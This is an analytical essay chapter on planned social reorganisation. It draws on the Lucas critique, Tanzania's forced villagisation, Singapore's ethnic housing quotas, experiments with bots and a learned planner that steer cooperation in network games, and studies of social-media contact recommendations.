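A forecast based on past behaviour assumes that people will keep behaving the same way, but a new policy can give them a reason to change. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection, now called the Lucas critique, to economic models in 1976. In the usual example, high inflation has gone along with low unemployment in the past, so a government hopes to create jobs by letting inflation rise. But the past pattern depended on people not expecting the policy. Once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they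 build it into wages, and the jobs do not appear.

A plan for neighbourhoods could fail because of how people respond to it. Suppose records show that children from poor families do better at school when they have richer friends, so planners house poor and rich families in the same neighbourhoods. Richer parents who hear of the plan may send their children to school elsewhere, and then the friendships the planners were counting on would not form.

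Koster and colleagues' method partly answers Lucas's objection, because their imitations learned how people respond to a range of rules rather than just one. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner but fell under the proportional rule, so players evidently did not learn to beat the planner as they got to know it. But players could only choose how many flowers to return. Residents of a town can also lie to the surveyors, swap flats, hire a lawyer or leave, and an imitation cannot learn these responses from a game in which nobody could make them.

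*LLM Economist* (2025) describes an attempt to simulate more of how people react. Its simulated taxpayers change their behaviour as tax rates change, so the planner has to keep recalculating the best rate. The taxpayers also vote periodically on who should be planner. This design is sensible, but the reactions still come from a language model and may share the faults of other simulated people.

Some macroeconomists defend forecasts of small policy changes by arguing that the public will take a long time to notice the changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) adopts this argument with some caution. The argument would not apply to an order to move house, which people would notice immediately. It also has the uncomfortable implication that designers can make their forecasts more reliable by keeping changes too small or too well hidden for people to react to.

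### When people know about the prediction

A prediction can change people's behaviour even before the designer acts on it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it will and withdraw their money. If a city announced that a certain community would probably break up, the families with somewhere else to go might leave first. The announcement could also prevent the break-up, if the neighbours took it as a warning and made peace.

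Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether merely believing in an AI's predictive power changes what people choose. They ran four online studies with 1,305 people, based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's problem, with a fictitious AI as the predictor. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The contents are fixed before she chooses, so taking both always pays a dollar more than taking only Box B.

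In the larger of the two studies in which each participant faced this set-up once, 45% gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15.3% when they thought a random generator had filled the box. Human experts' predictions had at least as much influence as an AI's in a further study, which used imagined situations such as a job interview. Participants made the equivalent choice 36.6% of the time under a human expert's prediction, 26.7% under an AI's, and 10.6% with no prediction.

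Naito and Shirado think the people who took only Box B treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. That reasoning is defensible, but with these sums it favours taking Box B alone only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who took only Box B did not clearly rate it higher than those who took both boxes. Many of those who took only Box B were probably following a hunch that they shouldn't try to outwit the AI.

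In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. For some of them the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the rest it always predicted Box B alone. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although its predictions never changed, because people in the first group increasingly took both boxes. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but much of it has a simpler explanation, which is that Box B was always empty in the first group and people learned not to choose it alone. Even so, 30.6% of that group still did in the final round.

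If a city spends less on a community because it expects the community to fail, it may cause the failure, and the forecast will then appear correct in the city's records.

### From a game to a town

Koster and colleagues suggest applying their method to auctions, recommendation algorithms and the queues in amusement parks, where data already exist and mistakes do little harm. These settings resemble their game, in which everyone wanted the same countable thing, a round took a minute or so, and a ruined field cost the players a few pounds. A town has few of these advantages, because its residents disagree about what would count as success and it cannot restore its resources and start again.

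Success in the laboratory justifies using simulations to choose which rules to try. If a rule for sharing a laundry or a repair budget fails even among simulated residents, planners have a reason to drop it before trying it on real ones. If several rules survive, planners can try the most promising one in a few buildings where residents agree to it, and the results from Koster and colleagues' players are a reason to prefer a rule that residents can understand. The evidence does not justify skipping that trial, or moving a particular person because her digital twin got on well with those of her new neighbours.

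Even a successful trial might not predict what would happen to a whole city. The first 150 volunteers to move into a planned community would still have their old friends across town and a neighbourhood to go back to. Once the city had regrouped all 900,000 residents, those friends would have moved too, and the old neighbourhood would no longer exist. Most of the trials in Vivalt's sample probably have a similar limitation, since they change things for some people while the society around them stays much the same.

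## Changing who lives together by order of the state

Governments have regrouped whole populations before, without testing their plans on simulated residents and usually without a trial. In the 1970s Tanzania moved millions of rural people into planned villages. Since 1989 Singapore has capped each ethnic group's share of every block of public housing. Both governments set rules about who could live where, and hoped this would help unite a country of many ethnic groups. Tanzania's farming suffered and the government gave up the policy in 1982, while Singapore's quotas are still in force and fairly popular.

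### Tanzania's villages

In the 1960s Tanzania had 12 million people from more than 120 ethnic groups. Nearly 95% of them lived in the countryside, mostly in scattered hamlets, according to *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025). President Julius Nyerere called his rural programme ujamaa, a Swahili word that roughly means "familyhood". He wanted people to live close together and farm together with modern methods. He argued in *Progress Comes with Production* that villages made better schools, clinics and water supplies possible.

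At first Julius Nyerere insisted on volunteers. If 20 people discussed starting a village and only seven agreed, he wrote in *Freedom and Development* (1968), the village should begin with seven. His reason was practical as well as moral. The first harvests might fail, and only people who understood why they were there would stay.

In *Peasants and Bureaucrats*, Coulson (1975) traces how the government abandoned this principle. In 1962 and 1963 people founded about 1,000 settlements on their own initiative. Officials could not supervise so many, so they turned to a small number of supervised schemes. There were never more than 40, and they wasted a great deal of money. From 1969 officials promised services to any group willing to call itself an ujamaa village, and many unproductive villages with little commitment to the idea received plenty of aid. That year the ruling party also banned the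 Ruvuma Development Association, a group of self-started villages that had inspired many of Nyerere's own ideas. Coulson suspects the party banned it because it had become too independent.

Local politicians had used threats as early as 1968, but the general order came on 6 November 1973 and required everyone in the countryside to live in a village by the end of 1976. District officials had few instructions on how to meet the deadline. Some used force, and African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) describes homes and entire villages burned to the ground.

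Estimates of the number of people moved differ widely. African Arguments cites Scott's figure of at least five million, while Mapolu, in *Tanzania*, puts it at as many as nine million between 1973 and 1975. Mapolu also reports that the villages' population rose from 2.0 million in 1973 to 13.1 million in 1976. That increase probably overstates the number who moved, since some farmers already lived in large villages that officials only had to register. Carlitz and colleagues note that most moves were short, usually within 8 km. Even a short move could separate a farmer from the land she knew.

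Officials chose many sites because they were beside a main road. In Karagwe people had to leave the fertile valleys where they farmed for roads along the hilltops, and in nearby Kibondo they had to leave fertile hills for a road below. In Mwanza the new houses covered some of the best cotton land. Coulson reports that these moves went ahead regardless of their effect on farming.

Food supplies soon ran short. Tanzania imported over 25,000 tons of maize in 1973, and between March 1974 and September 1975 it imported food worth 1,200 million shillings. As planting fell, most districts revived colonial by-laws that required each farmer to cultivate a minimum area. Dodoma planned to issue identity cards to farmers who had planted six acres for each wife, and to bar anyone without a card from buses, trains and planes. Coulson points out that if communal farming had worked, the government would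 have been limiting private plots instead of requiring them.

The harm from the badly placed villages is well documented, but the national total is not, and it is harder to say how much of the shortage the villages caused. In 1975 Coulson attributed the 1973 maize imports partly to drought, but Mapolu cites him for the view that rainfall over the decade does not explain the shortages. Mapolu says that output fell in many cases and rose slightly in a few, but he also gives annual growth of 5% for food crops from 1972 to 1980, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

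### What Tanzania gained

Supporters of the policy point first to schools. Only 7% of Tanzanians had completed any public education by 1967, and the 1978 census showed almost 90% enrolment. These figures measure different things, and the government had also nationalised the schools, so resettlement cannot explain all of the improvement. A doctoral thesis by Osafo-Kwaako, one of Carlitz's co-authors, compared areas and age groups and found that villagisation improved schooling and public services but reduced household consumption.

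Miguel's *Tribe or Nation?* compared two neighbouring rural districts, one in western Kenya and one in western Tanzania, with similar geography and colonial history. In the Kenyan district, communities with average ethnic diversity had 30% fewer school desks per pupil than communities with a single ethnic group. In the Tanzanian district, the gap was close to zero. Parents from different ethnic groups apparently found it easier to pay for things together in the Tanzanian district.

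Miguel's explanation is that Tanzania worked harder at building a nation, through its policies on language, education and local government. But he compares only one district on each side of the border, and the two countries differ in many other ways. Even if he is right, the comparison doesn't show that moving people helped.

Carlitz and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They compared people who were of primary-school age during ujamaa with people slightly too old or too young, in districts with more and less villagisation. An increase of one standard deviation in villagisation, about eight percentage points of a district's rural population, strengthened the school-age group's identification with Tanzania relative to their ethnic group by 0.23 standard deviations. Men in this group were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to marry outside their ethnic group.

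Among people who had not been at primary school during the policy, national identity was no stronger in heavily villagised districts than in others, so moving house alone seems to have done little to strengthen it. Carlitz and colleagues think the effect came from the new political education in village schools, which taught children to put the nation before the tribe. They also think resettlement made these lessons more effective by breaking up old hierarchies, since bureaucrats and village councils had replaced the chiefs.

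The same people were more willing to accept one-party rule and less inclined to demand accountability from leaders. Their trust in other ethnic groups barely changed. If Nyerere wanted a population loyal to the new state, he partly succeeded. But he had hoped that villagers would run their own affairs, and the schooling seems to have made them less likely to insist on doing so.

### Singapore's quotas

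Singapore's planners started from a different position because the state was already the main builder of homes. It had mixed the ethnic groups when it first allocated flats, but owners could resell from 1971, and by the late 1980s the groups were separating again. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) reports that Malays made up about 15% of the population but 30% of residents in towns like Bedok and Tampines. Singapore's Ministry of National Development (2021) accepts that people had understandable reasons for moving, such as living near family or finding an affordable flat, but objects to the separation that these moves together produced.

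The Ethnic Integration Policy of 1989 limits the share of flats that each group may own, in each block and in each neighbourhood. Wong (2012), in *Estimating Ethnic Preferences Using Ethnic Housing Quotas in Singapore*, gives the average sizes as 74 households for a block and 4,000 for a neighbourhood. SG101's *HDB Ethnic Integration Policy (1989)* lists the limits:

| Group | Neighbourhood limit, 1989 | Block limit, 1989 |
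|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 84% | 87% |
| Malay | 22% | 25% |
| Indian and other | 10% (12% since 2010) | 13% (15% since 2010) |

Each group's limit is somewhat above its share of the population, which leaves room for local variation. When a block or neighbourhood reaches a group's limit, the housing board refuses any sale that would raise that group's share further. It allows sales between members of the same group, and it has never evicted owners to bring a block back under a limit.

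Suppose a block has 100 flats, of which Chinese households own 87, Malays eight, and Indians and others five. A Malay owner wants to sell. A Chinese family offers S$520,000, and the best offer from anyone else is S$500,000. The board would refuse the Chinese family because they would raise the number of Chinese households to 88, so the Malay owner has to take S$20,000 less or wait. Her Chinese neighbour can accept S$520,000 from the same family, since one Chinese household would replace another.

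A loss of that size is realistic. Wong (2013), in *Estimating the Distortionary Effects of Ethnic Quotas in Singapore Using Housing Transactions*, matched more than 500,000 names in the phone book to ethnic groups and compared blocks on either side of the quota limits. Prices differed by 3% to 5%, and flats under the restrictions took 1 to 1.4 months longer to sell.

Chinese owners can run into the limits too, but they have more potential buyers from their own group. The housing board granted 128 of the 411 appeals it received in 2022, as Tang (2023) reports in *One third of ethnic integration housing policy appeals succeeded in 2022*. Of the successful appeals, 92 came from owners in the Indian and other category, 29 from Malay owners and only seven from Chinese owners. *How structural racism penalises minorities* (2021) calls the policy the best example of structural discrimination in Singapore.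 The ministry concedes that some sellers may feel they are personally paying for something that benefits everyone. It also points out that the buyer may gain what the seller loses, though this does little to help the seller.

The government has since made concessions. The share of successful appeals rose from 14% in 2018 to 21% in 2020 and about 31% in 2022. In 2022 the government also began buying back flats from some owners who could not find an eligible buyer. Leong (2026), in *Tracking Ethnic Integration Policy*, thinks this has eased the problem, although nobody has yet evaluated the scheme's effect.

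### Whether the quotas produced mixing

The limits rule out the most extreme concentrations almost by definition, but it is less clear how much mixing they have added. Leong finds that 24.4% of blocks had reached at least one ethnic limit in 1989, 27.9% in 2016 and 30.8% in 2025. He takes this as a sign that ethnic clustering will persist. The ministry used a similar figure in 2021 to argue that Singapore still needs the limits. Both readings are plausible, but the figures cannot show how far the groups would have separated without the policy.

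There is a good theoretical case for some central rule here. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become segregated even if most people would be content with a mix, because each family that moves changes the mix for its neighbours. Wong explains that quotas could help households coordinate on the mixed outcome. Her estimates give this some support, since all three groups wanted some neighbours of their own ethnicity but, once they had enough, preferred the next neighbour to come from another group. Under the quotas, though, only about a third of neighbourhoods were close to the best mix in her model.

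This is a counterexample to a simple reading of Hayek. Even if every buyer in Singapore knows her own circumstances perfectly, the buyers together may still produce neighbourhoods that few of them wanted. The state can help by setting a central rule, without knowing much about any of them.

Singapore can set the ethnic composition of a housing block, but it has much less control over whether the residents talk to each other or become friends. Leong notes that people can keep apart even in shared places, for example when they don't want to sit next to someone of another race. He reports that living near community clubs, hawker centres and similar places predicts more confidence between groups, so he wants planners to pay more attention to the quality of contact.

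### Scott's four conditions

Scott thought the worst disasters of state planning happened when four conditions combined. The state organises society so that officials can record and rearrange it. Its leaders believe in redesigning life on scientific lines, a belief Scott called high modernism. The state is willing and able to use force, and society is too weak to resist.

| Condition | Tanzania in the 1970s | Singapore since 1989 |
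|---|---|---|
| Administrative ordering | Registered villages, often with houses in straight lines | Ethnicity on every identity card, and official approval of every resale |
| High-modernist belief | Faith in large farms, tractors and "proper" villages | Faith in planned towns, but a modest aim for the quotas |
| A state able to coerce | One legal party, and officials who used force | A dominant party that brought in the quotas two weeks after the debate |
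| A society unable to resist | A banned village association and displaced chiefs | A weak opposition, but elections, appeals and public criticism |

Tanzania fits these conditions fairly well, although Nyerere himself had written some of the best arguments against forced villages. A leader's stated doubts evidently don't protect people once officials have a deadline. The peasants had more power than the fourth condition suggests. They rarely fought back, but some ran away from the villages, and western regions planned to send them home.

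Singapore meets Scott's first condition more fully than Tanzania ever did. Its officials know the ethnicity of every owner in every block and can stop any sale. It meets the next two conditions at least in part. If Scott's conditions explain the different results, the fourth must account for most of the difference, but Singapore's politics in 1989 were not especially open.

A better explanation may be that the quotas restrict people so little. Owners can stay in their flats for life, and buyers can choose any flat for sale that their group's limit leaves open. Nobody's job depends on which block they live in, whereas Tanzania's farmers lost access to the land they depended on. People harmed by the quotas can usually quantify the harm and appeal.

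### Ethiopia and Romania

Ethiopia had all four conditions in a harsher form. In 1985 the military government of Mengistu Haile Mariam began a campaign to gather farmers into villages laid out on a grid. Carlitz and colleagues cite a total of 12 million people. When the government loosened its control of farming in 1990, many families took their houses apart and went back to their old land, which is strong evidence that they disliked the new sites. Carlitz and colleagues also note that continued conflict and the fall of the ruling party followed the campaign. But rebels had been fighting the government for years before it began, so the villages were at most one cause among several.

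A government can seem to meet the conditions and still fail to carry out its plan, as Romania's did. In 1988 President Nicolae Ceaușescu announced that he would eliminate about half of the country's 13,000 villages by 2000 and concentrate their residents in larger rural centres. He had the administration, the ideology and the secret police, and Romanians could hardly object in public. Demolition had reached only a few villages, mostly near Bucharest, when the revolution of December 1989 overthrew him and the new government cancelled the plan.

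The Romanian case suggests a problem with the fourth condition. In 1988 most observers would have said Romanian society was too weak to resist, but a year later it brought down the government. If we can judge a society's weakness only after a plan has succeeded or failed, the condition isn't much use for predicting which plans will end badly.

### The cases Scott left out

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott chose schemes that had failed because he wanted to explain failure. Rosenberg's review lists some of them, including Soviet collectivisation and compulsory villages in Tanzania, Mozambique and Ethiopia. Selecting cases this way is reasonable when looking for causes, but it limits the conclusions one can draw.

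If every disaster in Scott's sample had the four conditions, that is some evidence that disasters need them. But the sample leaves out the successes, so it can't show how often a state with all four conditions produces a disaster. The first condition, administrative ordering, would also appear in nearly every case because Scott chose to study state planning.

Singapore's original housing programme is a useful case. Wong describes how the government set up the housing board in 1960, when many people lived in slums and crowded settlements. The share of Singaporeans in public housing rose from 9% to 82%. This changed who lived beside whom much more than the quotas did, and it was directed by planners who believed in comprehensive new towns and were backed by a strong state. Most people would count it as a success, though some of the families who had to leave their villages might not.

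If other successes look similar, Scott's list cannot fully explain the disasters. The outcome may also depend on whether the new homes were better than the old ones, whether people could still earn a living, and whether the work went slowly enough for officials to learn from it. Singapore did well on all of these, but its economy was also growing fast, so its case alone cannot show which factors mattered. A proper test would start with a list of planned reorganisations compiled by someone who didn't know how they ended.

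The answer would also depend on how success is measured. Tanzania counts as a failure on harvests, but a researcher who looked only at school enrolment or national identity might count it as a success.

### What better computation would have changed

Some of Tanzania's mistakes were errors of calculation. A soil map and a terrain model would have shown at once that the hilltop sites in Karagwe were unsuitable. Software could also have compared thousands of possible sites by water, soil and walking distance. By 1977 the average village had about 1,850 people. If each household had five people and six acres, a village's fields would have covered about nine square kilometres, so the outer plots would have been 1.7 km from the centre even if all the surrounding land was good. Farmers who rested their land in rotation would have had to walk further.

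However, officials hardly needed a computer to work this out. Any farmer in Karagwe could have told them that the hilltops were worse land, and the arithmetic was simple, but the officials still applied the road rule. Scott thought the planners were following a picture of what modern rural life should look like, and that their belief in it was "almost impervious to criticism or disconfirming evidence". If he was right, a model that recommended scattered farms would have had little effect, and the planners would probably have used it to find the best sites along the roads instead.

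Monitoring would have been a more valuable use of computers. Some villages on the Rufiji river had registered as advanced cooperatives although nobody there farmed communally, and officials might have discovered this from satellite images within a season. But monitoring only helps if someone in charge wants accurate information. Coulson describes officials proudly announcing that a million people had moved in Mwanza alone. More accurate counts of people moved would have encouraged the same haste.

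Better computation would have done even less to solve the problem of compulsion. Farmers withheld their effort from communal fields because they preferred to work for themselves, not because the government had misjudged their preferences. The government already knew this, or it would not have needed the by-laws. The party also had a working example of voluntary villages in Ruvuma and banned it.

Computers might also have closed some of the gaps in enforcement that protected people. District officials enforced the order with different degrees of conviction, and in 1978 the share of rural people in registered villages ranged from 52% in one district to 100% in others. A government with a live register of every household could have found the 48% in that district who lived outside registered villages. Dodoma's travel ban would also be much easier to enforce with digital tickets than with paper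 cards.

The case for using computation is stronger in Singapore, where the design mostly works. The housing board could estimate how likely a block is to reach a quota limit and warn a Malay buyer before she pays full price for a flat that may be hard to resell. It could also calculate how much money the quota has cost each seller and pay her that amount, though the government would still have to decide that taxpayers should bear the cost. Leong suggests going further and using records of where people spend time together to encourage contact between groups. That might work, but the state would have to track people's friendships as well as their housing.

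The invented city could avoid Tanzania's worst mistakes by copying Singapore's method, filling its 6,000 communities as homes fall vacant and leaving everyone else where they are. If 5% of households move in a typical year, it would take about 14 years for half of them to move at least once. That would be too slow for planners in a hurry, but it would give them time to see whether the early communities were working before most residents had joined one.

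## Changing who is connected to whom by algorithm

Tanzania and Singapore had to reorganise communities through housing. An algorithm can change who deals with whom without moving anyone. It can introduce two people or suggest that they stop dealing with each other, and either person can ignore the advice. Researchers have tried this on small groups of strangers playing games for money, and social media companies do something similar when they suggest new contacts.

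### Bots that offered a change of partner

The two best-known experiments used nearly the same game. Sixteen strangers start in a network, each with a few neighbours. In every round, each player makes one choice that applies to all her neighbours. She either cooperates, which costs her 5 cents per neighbour and gives each of them 10 cents, or defects, which costs and gives nothing. If she has four neighbours and they all cooperate, she receives 40 cents, but cooperating herself would cost her 20. Defecting therefore always pays better, but if everyone defects, nobody receives anything.

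Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, recruited 1,024 people for 64 of these groups, which played for 30 rounds. Between rounds, the software picked 5% of the pairs at random and let one member of each make or break a tie, after seeing whether the other had just cooperated. In most groups the researchers also added bots, which were simple programs with fixed rules. In the main experiment there were 16, each linked to one person. Some of them offered that person an extra chance to change partners, which the person could ignore. The results depended heavily on what the bots offered:

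| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no bots in the group) | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or break a tie with someone chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| To make a tie with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To break a tie with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots did little to stop the decline in cooperation when they only cooperated, without offering anyone a new partner, or when they copied their neighbour's last move. The offers to drop defectors worked even when players knew which neighbours were bots. In a further experiment, even a single bot with a mixed strategy helped.

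The rise from 60.4% to 79.4% somewhat overstates the benefit, because those groups happened to start below the 68.2% average across all the main conditions. The random offers are a better comparison than the groups without bots, since they gave people just as many extra chances to change partners. Groups given random offers ended 32 points above the groups without bots, and the offers to drop defectors added another 11. With only eight groups in each row, these gaps are rough, but much of the benefit seems to have come from letting people change partners more often, which takes very little design.

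### A planner that learned its own rule

Three years later, a team at Google DeepMind tried a central planner instead of scattered bots. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) compared four ways of managing the network, using 768 people in 48 groups of 16. The players did not know in advance that the game would last 15 rounds.

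In each round the planner received a map of the whole network and each player's latest choice. It then recommended ties to make or break, and players could accept or refuse. Like the planner in the flower game, it had been trained on simulated players. Its reward combined the players' earnings with a score for the quality of its recommendations.

Cooperation began at 69.5% on average. By the last round, it was 77.7% under the learned planner and 42.8% in networks that never changed. It was 57.0% with random advice and 61.2% under a rule that first separated defectors from cooperators and then linked cooperators to each other.

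That last figure should worry anyone hoping to copy a method from one setting to another. Shirado and Christakis had found that cutting ties with defectors raised cooperation, but when McKee and colleagues used the same rule in their own groups, cooperation fell. McKee's version had a central program make the suggestions and add some random ones, but these changes were small compared with the difference between any such game and a neighbourhood.

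The learned planner treated defectors in a way the researchers had not expected. It nearly always recommended linking two cooperators, and it recommended breaking any tie between two defectors. Early in the game it introduced many defectors to cooperators, but later it became more protective of the cooperators. By round 10 the typical defector had only a few neighbours, nearly all cooperators, while cooperators had many neighbours of both kinds.

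Earlier researchers mostly explained cooperation in such networks by the threat of exclusion, which makes defecting less profitable. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because defectors on average never earned less than cooperators. McKee and colleagues suggest that participants also cooperated because they wanted to be fair or to conform.

To test whether the planner was doing something more obscure, the team wrote a simple rule that imitated its pattern. The rule uses only the round number and the two players' latest choices. It recommends breaking a tie between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. Fourteen new groups did about as well under this rule as under the neural network. As in the flower game, the trained system was most useful for discovering a rule that people could then write down.

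### Why leniency worked in only one experiment

Shirado and Christakis had also tried bots that were friendly to defectors, offering people new ties with cooperators throughout the game. Cooperation fell to 31.7%, their worst result.

The most likely reason is that these bots never offered to break a tie. Defectors could keep connecting to cooperators, who then had to give to more people and had less reason to continue. Shirado and Christakis found that people were less likely to cooperate when they had more neighbours, but more likely to when more of those neighbours were cooperative. The learned planner gave defectors cooperative neighbours but kept their neighbourhoods small.

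Two further tests by McKee and colleagues support this explanation. One planner made the network about as dense as the learned planner had, but ignored how people behaved, and cooperation declined. Another added as many ties as it could, and cooperation collapsed. These experiments offer little support for a city simply trying to get its residents to know more people.

### How many bots a network might need

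Bots can also influence a group by joining its network as neighbours. Fu, Chen and Christakis worked out mathematically how many bots a network would need to have this effect (*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*, 2026).

In the basic model, everyone has the same number of neighbours, *k*, and nobody changes partners. Bots occupy a share *p* of the positions in the network, chosen at random. Each ordinary member either cooperates, giving up *c* per neighbour so that each neighbour gains *b*, or defects. Members occasionally copy a neighbour's behaviour, and are more likely to copy neighbours who earn more. A reciprocating bot cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Cooperation counts as favoured if more than half of the ordinary members cooperate over the long run.

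If members start out willing to copy only each other, the smallest share of reciprocating bots at which this happens is

$$p^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{(c/b)\,k-1}{k-1}\right)$$

When the benefit is more than *k* times the cost, the formula gives zero, so the network needs no bots. With four neighbours and a benefit of twice the cost, as in the laboratory games, it gives (2 − 1)/3, or one third of the positions. Bots that did not affect anyone's earnings could also help by reducing contact between cooperators and defectors, but they would have to fill two thirds of the positions.

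Adding bots beyond the minimum increases cooperation only up to a point. In the simulations, with 800 positions, four neighbours per position and a benefit of 3.5 times the cost, cooperation peaked when bots filled 40% to 50% of the network. At first, added bots reward cooperators and shield them from defectors. But ordinary members in this model learn only from each other, so once bots surround them, cooperators can no longer form clusters and defectors have few cooperators to copy. If bots filled nearly every position, cooperation would fall back towards half.

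The city of 900,000 would need 600,000 bots to reach a share of 40%, because the share counts bots and people together. The minimum of one third would take 450,000. If each resident dealt with 150 others instead of four, and the benefit was still twice the cost, the minimum would rise to almost half, or nearly one bot per resident. Residents would then deal with about as many bots as people.

These numbers come from a model, and nobody has tested them on people. The model also assumes that people copy whoever earns more, which is hard to reconcile with McKee and colleagues' groups, where cooperation rose even though defectors earned at least as much as cooperators. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that real people may change their behaviour in other ways. When they added language-model agents and less regular networks to the simulations, they again found a minimum and a best level, but the ordinary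 members were still simulated.

The assumption that people respond to what a bot does, and not to what it is, may be less of a problem than it looks. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a similar game. Some groups were told that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the label did not. However, the players saw only anonymous group results, and a resident might mind more if she discovered that half her acquaintances were software.

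### What contact recommendations have changed

Social media companies can change connections among real acquaintances on a much larger scale. When Facebook introduced "people you may know", users made considerably more links, according to research cited in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations* (2017). More of those links also joined people who already had a friend in common. Recommending friends can therefore make people's networks more inward-looking.

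The best evidence that such tools can affect people's lives comes from the professional networking site LinkedIn. As Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* explains, its engineers ended up running social experiments while adjusting the recommendation algorithm. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) analysed five years of these changes, which randomly varied how many weak ties the site recommended to more than 20 million people. A weak tie here is a contact with whom someone shares few mutual connections or rarely exchanges messages.

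Weaker ties led to more job moves, but only up to a point when tie strength was measured by mutual connections. Adding a contact helped most when the two people had some connections in common, and the benefit fell beyond about ten. In the same data, strong ties were correlated with more job moves, so a designer who relied on that correlation would have recommended the wrong people.

A Twitter experiment was less encouraging. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) examined whether new users stay longer if the accounts they follow come from different social circles. Among ordinary users, those with more varied networks stayed longer. The researchers then randomly varied the top 20 recommended accounts for about 500,000 new users, drawing them from one, two or three clusters, or leaving the usual list unchanged.

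Only about 2% of these users followed exactly the 20 suggested accounts. Among them, similarity between the accounts people followed was 64% higher in the least varied condition than in the most varied one, and a gap remained over time. Three months later, about the same proportion in each condition were still using Twitter. Among people who followed 30 accounts, some recommended and some they chose themselves, the recommendations barely affected how varied their networks were.

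Su and colleagues conclude that the original correlation largely reflected the kind of people who build varied networks. Their result applies to a small and unusual group, and staying on Twitter is a poor measure of whether people benefit from their contacts. Even so, it is a reason for planners not to assume that, because well-connected people do well, rearranging everyone's connections would help others do well too.

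LinkedIn may have succeeded because a new contact there can pass on something specific, such as news of a vacancy. Neither experiment shows that recommendations can make a group more trusting or more willing to share work. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) points out that platforms rarely publish their experiments, so there may be relevant results that nobody outside the companies has seen.

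### A platform designed around communities

In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) propose a "prosocial" platform that would deliberately take communities into account. They argue that today's platforms use information about people's social ties to choose what to show them, but do little to maintain those ties and often damage them.

Their alternative represents society as a hypergraph. An ordinary network links people in pairs, while a hypergraph can link any number of people in one group, and a person can belong to many groups. Someone might share one community with her colleagues, another with her church and a third with people who hold similar views on housing. This is closer to how people live than a plan that gives each resident one community of 150.

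The platform would identify some communities from explicit membership and others from clusters of shared attitudes. It would label posts to show which communities accept them and which are divided. It would rank posts with those communities in mind and help people form new groups that cut across existing ones. Members and communities could pay subscriptions to give more weight to the content they value, and the platform would subsidise groups that are new or poorly served.

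Weyl and colleagues say they do not intend to be "highly prescriptive", and they offer the design for others to adapt. Weyl told TIME that users should be able to see which way an algorithm is pushing them, so they can choose to go another way. That would be an improvement on a recommendation system whose purpose users have to guess.

The proposal spreads power more widely than central design does, but someone would still have to make the decisions that shape the result. People with similar attitudes may not think of themselves as a community until the platform labels them one, and the label could deepen a division that hardly mattered before. The payments also let richer groups buy more weight. Subsidies could correct this, but whoever awards them would be deciding which communities deserve to grow.

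### From sixteen players to a town

The closest thing to a field trial of algorithmic grouping among people who live together took place at the United States Air Force Academy. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, wanted to help the weakest students. Using data from earlier years, when the academy had assigned students to groups at random, they estimated how much different kinds of classmates affected each other's results. An algorithm then used the estimates to design the best groups for half of the new students.

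The weakest students in the designed groups did worse than they would have otherwise. Students avoided the classmates the researchers had meant them to mix with and formed smaller circles of people like themselves. In the working paper, subtitled *The Lucas Critique Meets Peer Effects*, Carrell and colleagues describe social dynamics "entirely different" from those in the earlier data. The old estimates stopped holding once the researchers used them to choose the groups.

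The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Man of System* (2013), admitted some pleasure in this result because he dislikes arguments that treat people as means. His title comes from Adam Smith's warning against the "man of system" who thinks he can arrange people like chess pieces. The study shows why success in the network games is weak evidence about a town. Linked players in those games automatically affected each other's earnings, whereas the academy's algorithm could put two students in the same group but could not make them study together. A different mix of students might have worked, so the study does not show that every designed group will fail.

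The games also had a single measurable goal, which cooperation always served. In a town, shopkeepers may cooperate to fix prices, and neighbours may cooperate to keep a newcomer out. A planner that recorded only who helped whom would strengthen these ties along with the useful ones.

The players in McKee and colleagues' study had no history together. They could drop a neighbour and lose only future payments, whereas a resident's difficult neighbour may also be her brother or her landlord. Sessions lasted about 27 minutes on average, and during that time cooperators put up with an arrangement in which defectors earned at least as much as they did. Residents who had cleaned a shared kitchen for three years might be less patient with those who had never cleaned it.

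Nobody in the games could contest the planner's aim or organise against it. McKee and colleagues acknowledge this, ask who should direct and pay for such systems, and suggest that people might be able to opt out of dealing with the planner entirely.

The right to refuse a recommendation protects only the person who receives it. In Shirado and Christakis's experiment, a player could accept an offer to break a tie without the neighbour's consent. In a town, the system might wrongly class someone as uncooperative because she was ill and had stopped turning up. She could decline every suggestion she received and still lose her friends, without ever learning that an algorithm had advised them to drop her.

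## Changing what people believe and expect of one another

If nobody swept the landing on a resident's old staircase, she probably won't start sweeping the new one just because an algorithm chose her neighbours well. The planners would have to change what she and her neighbours expect of each other, which can differ from changing their opinions.

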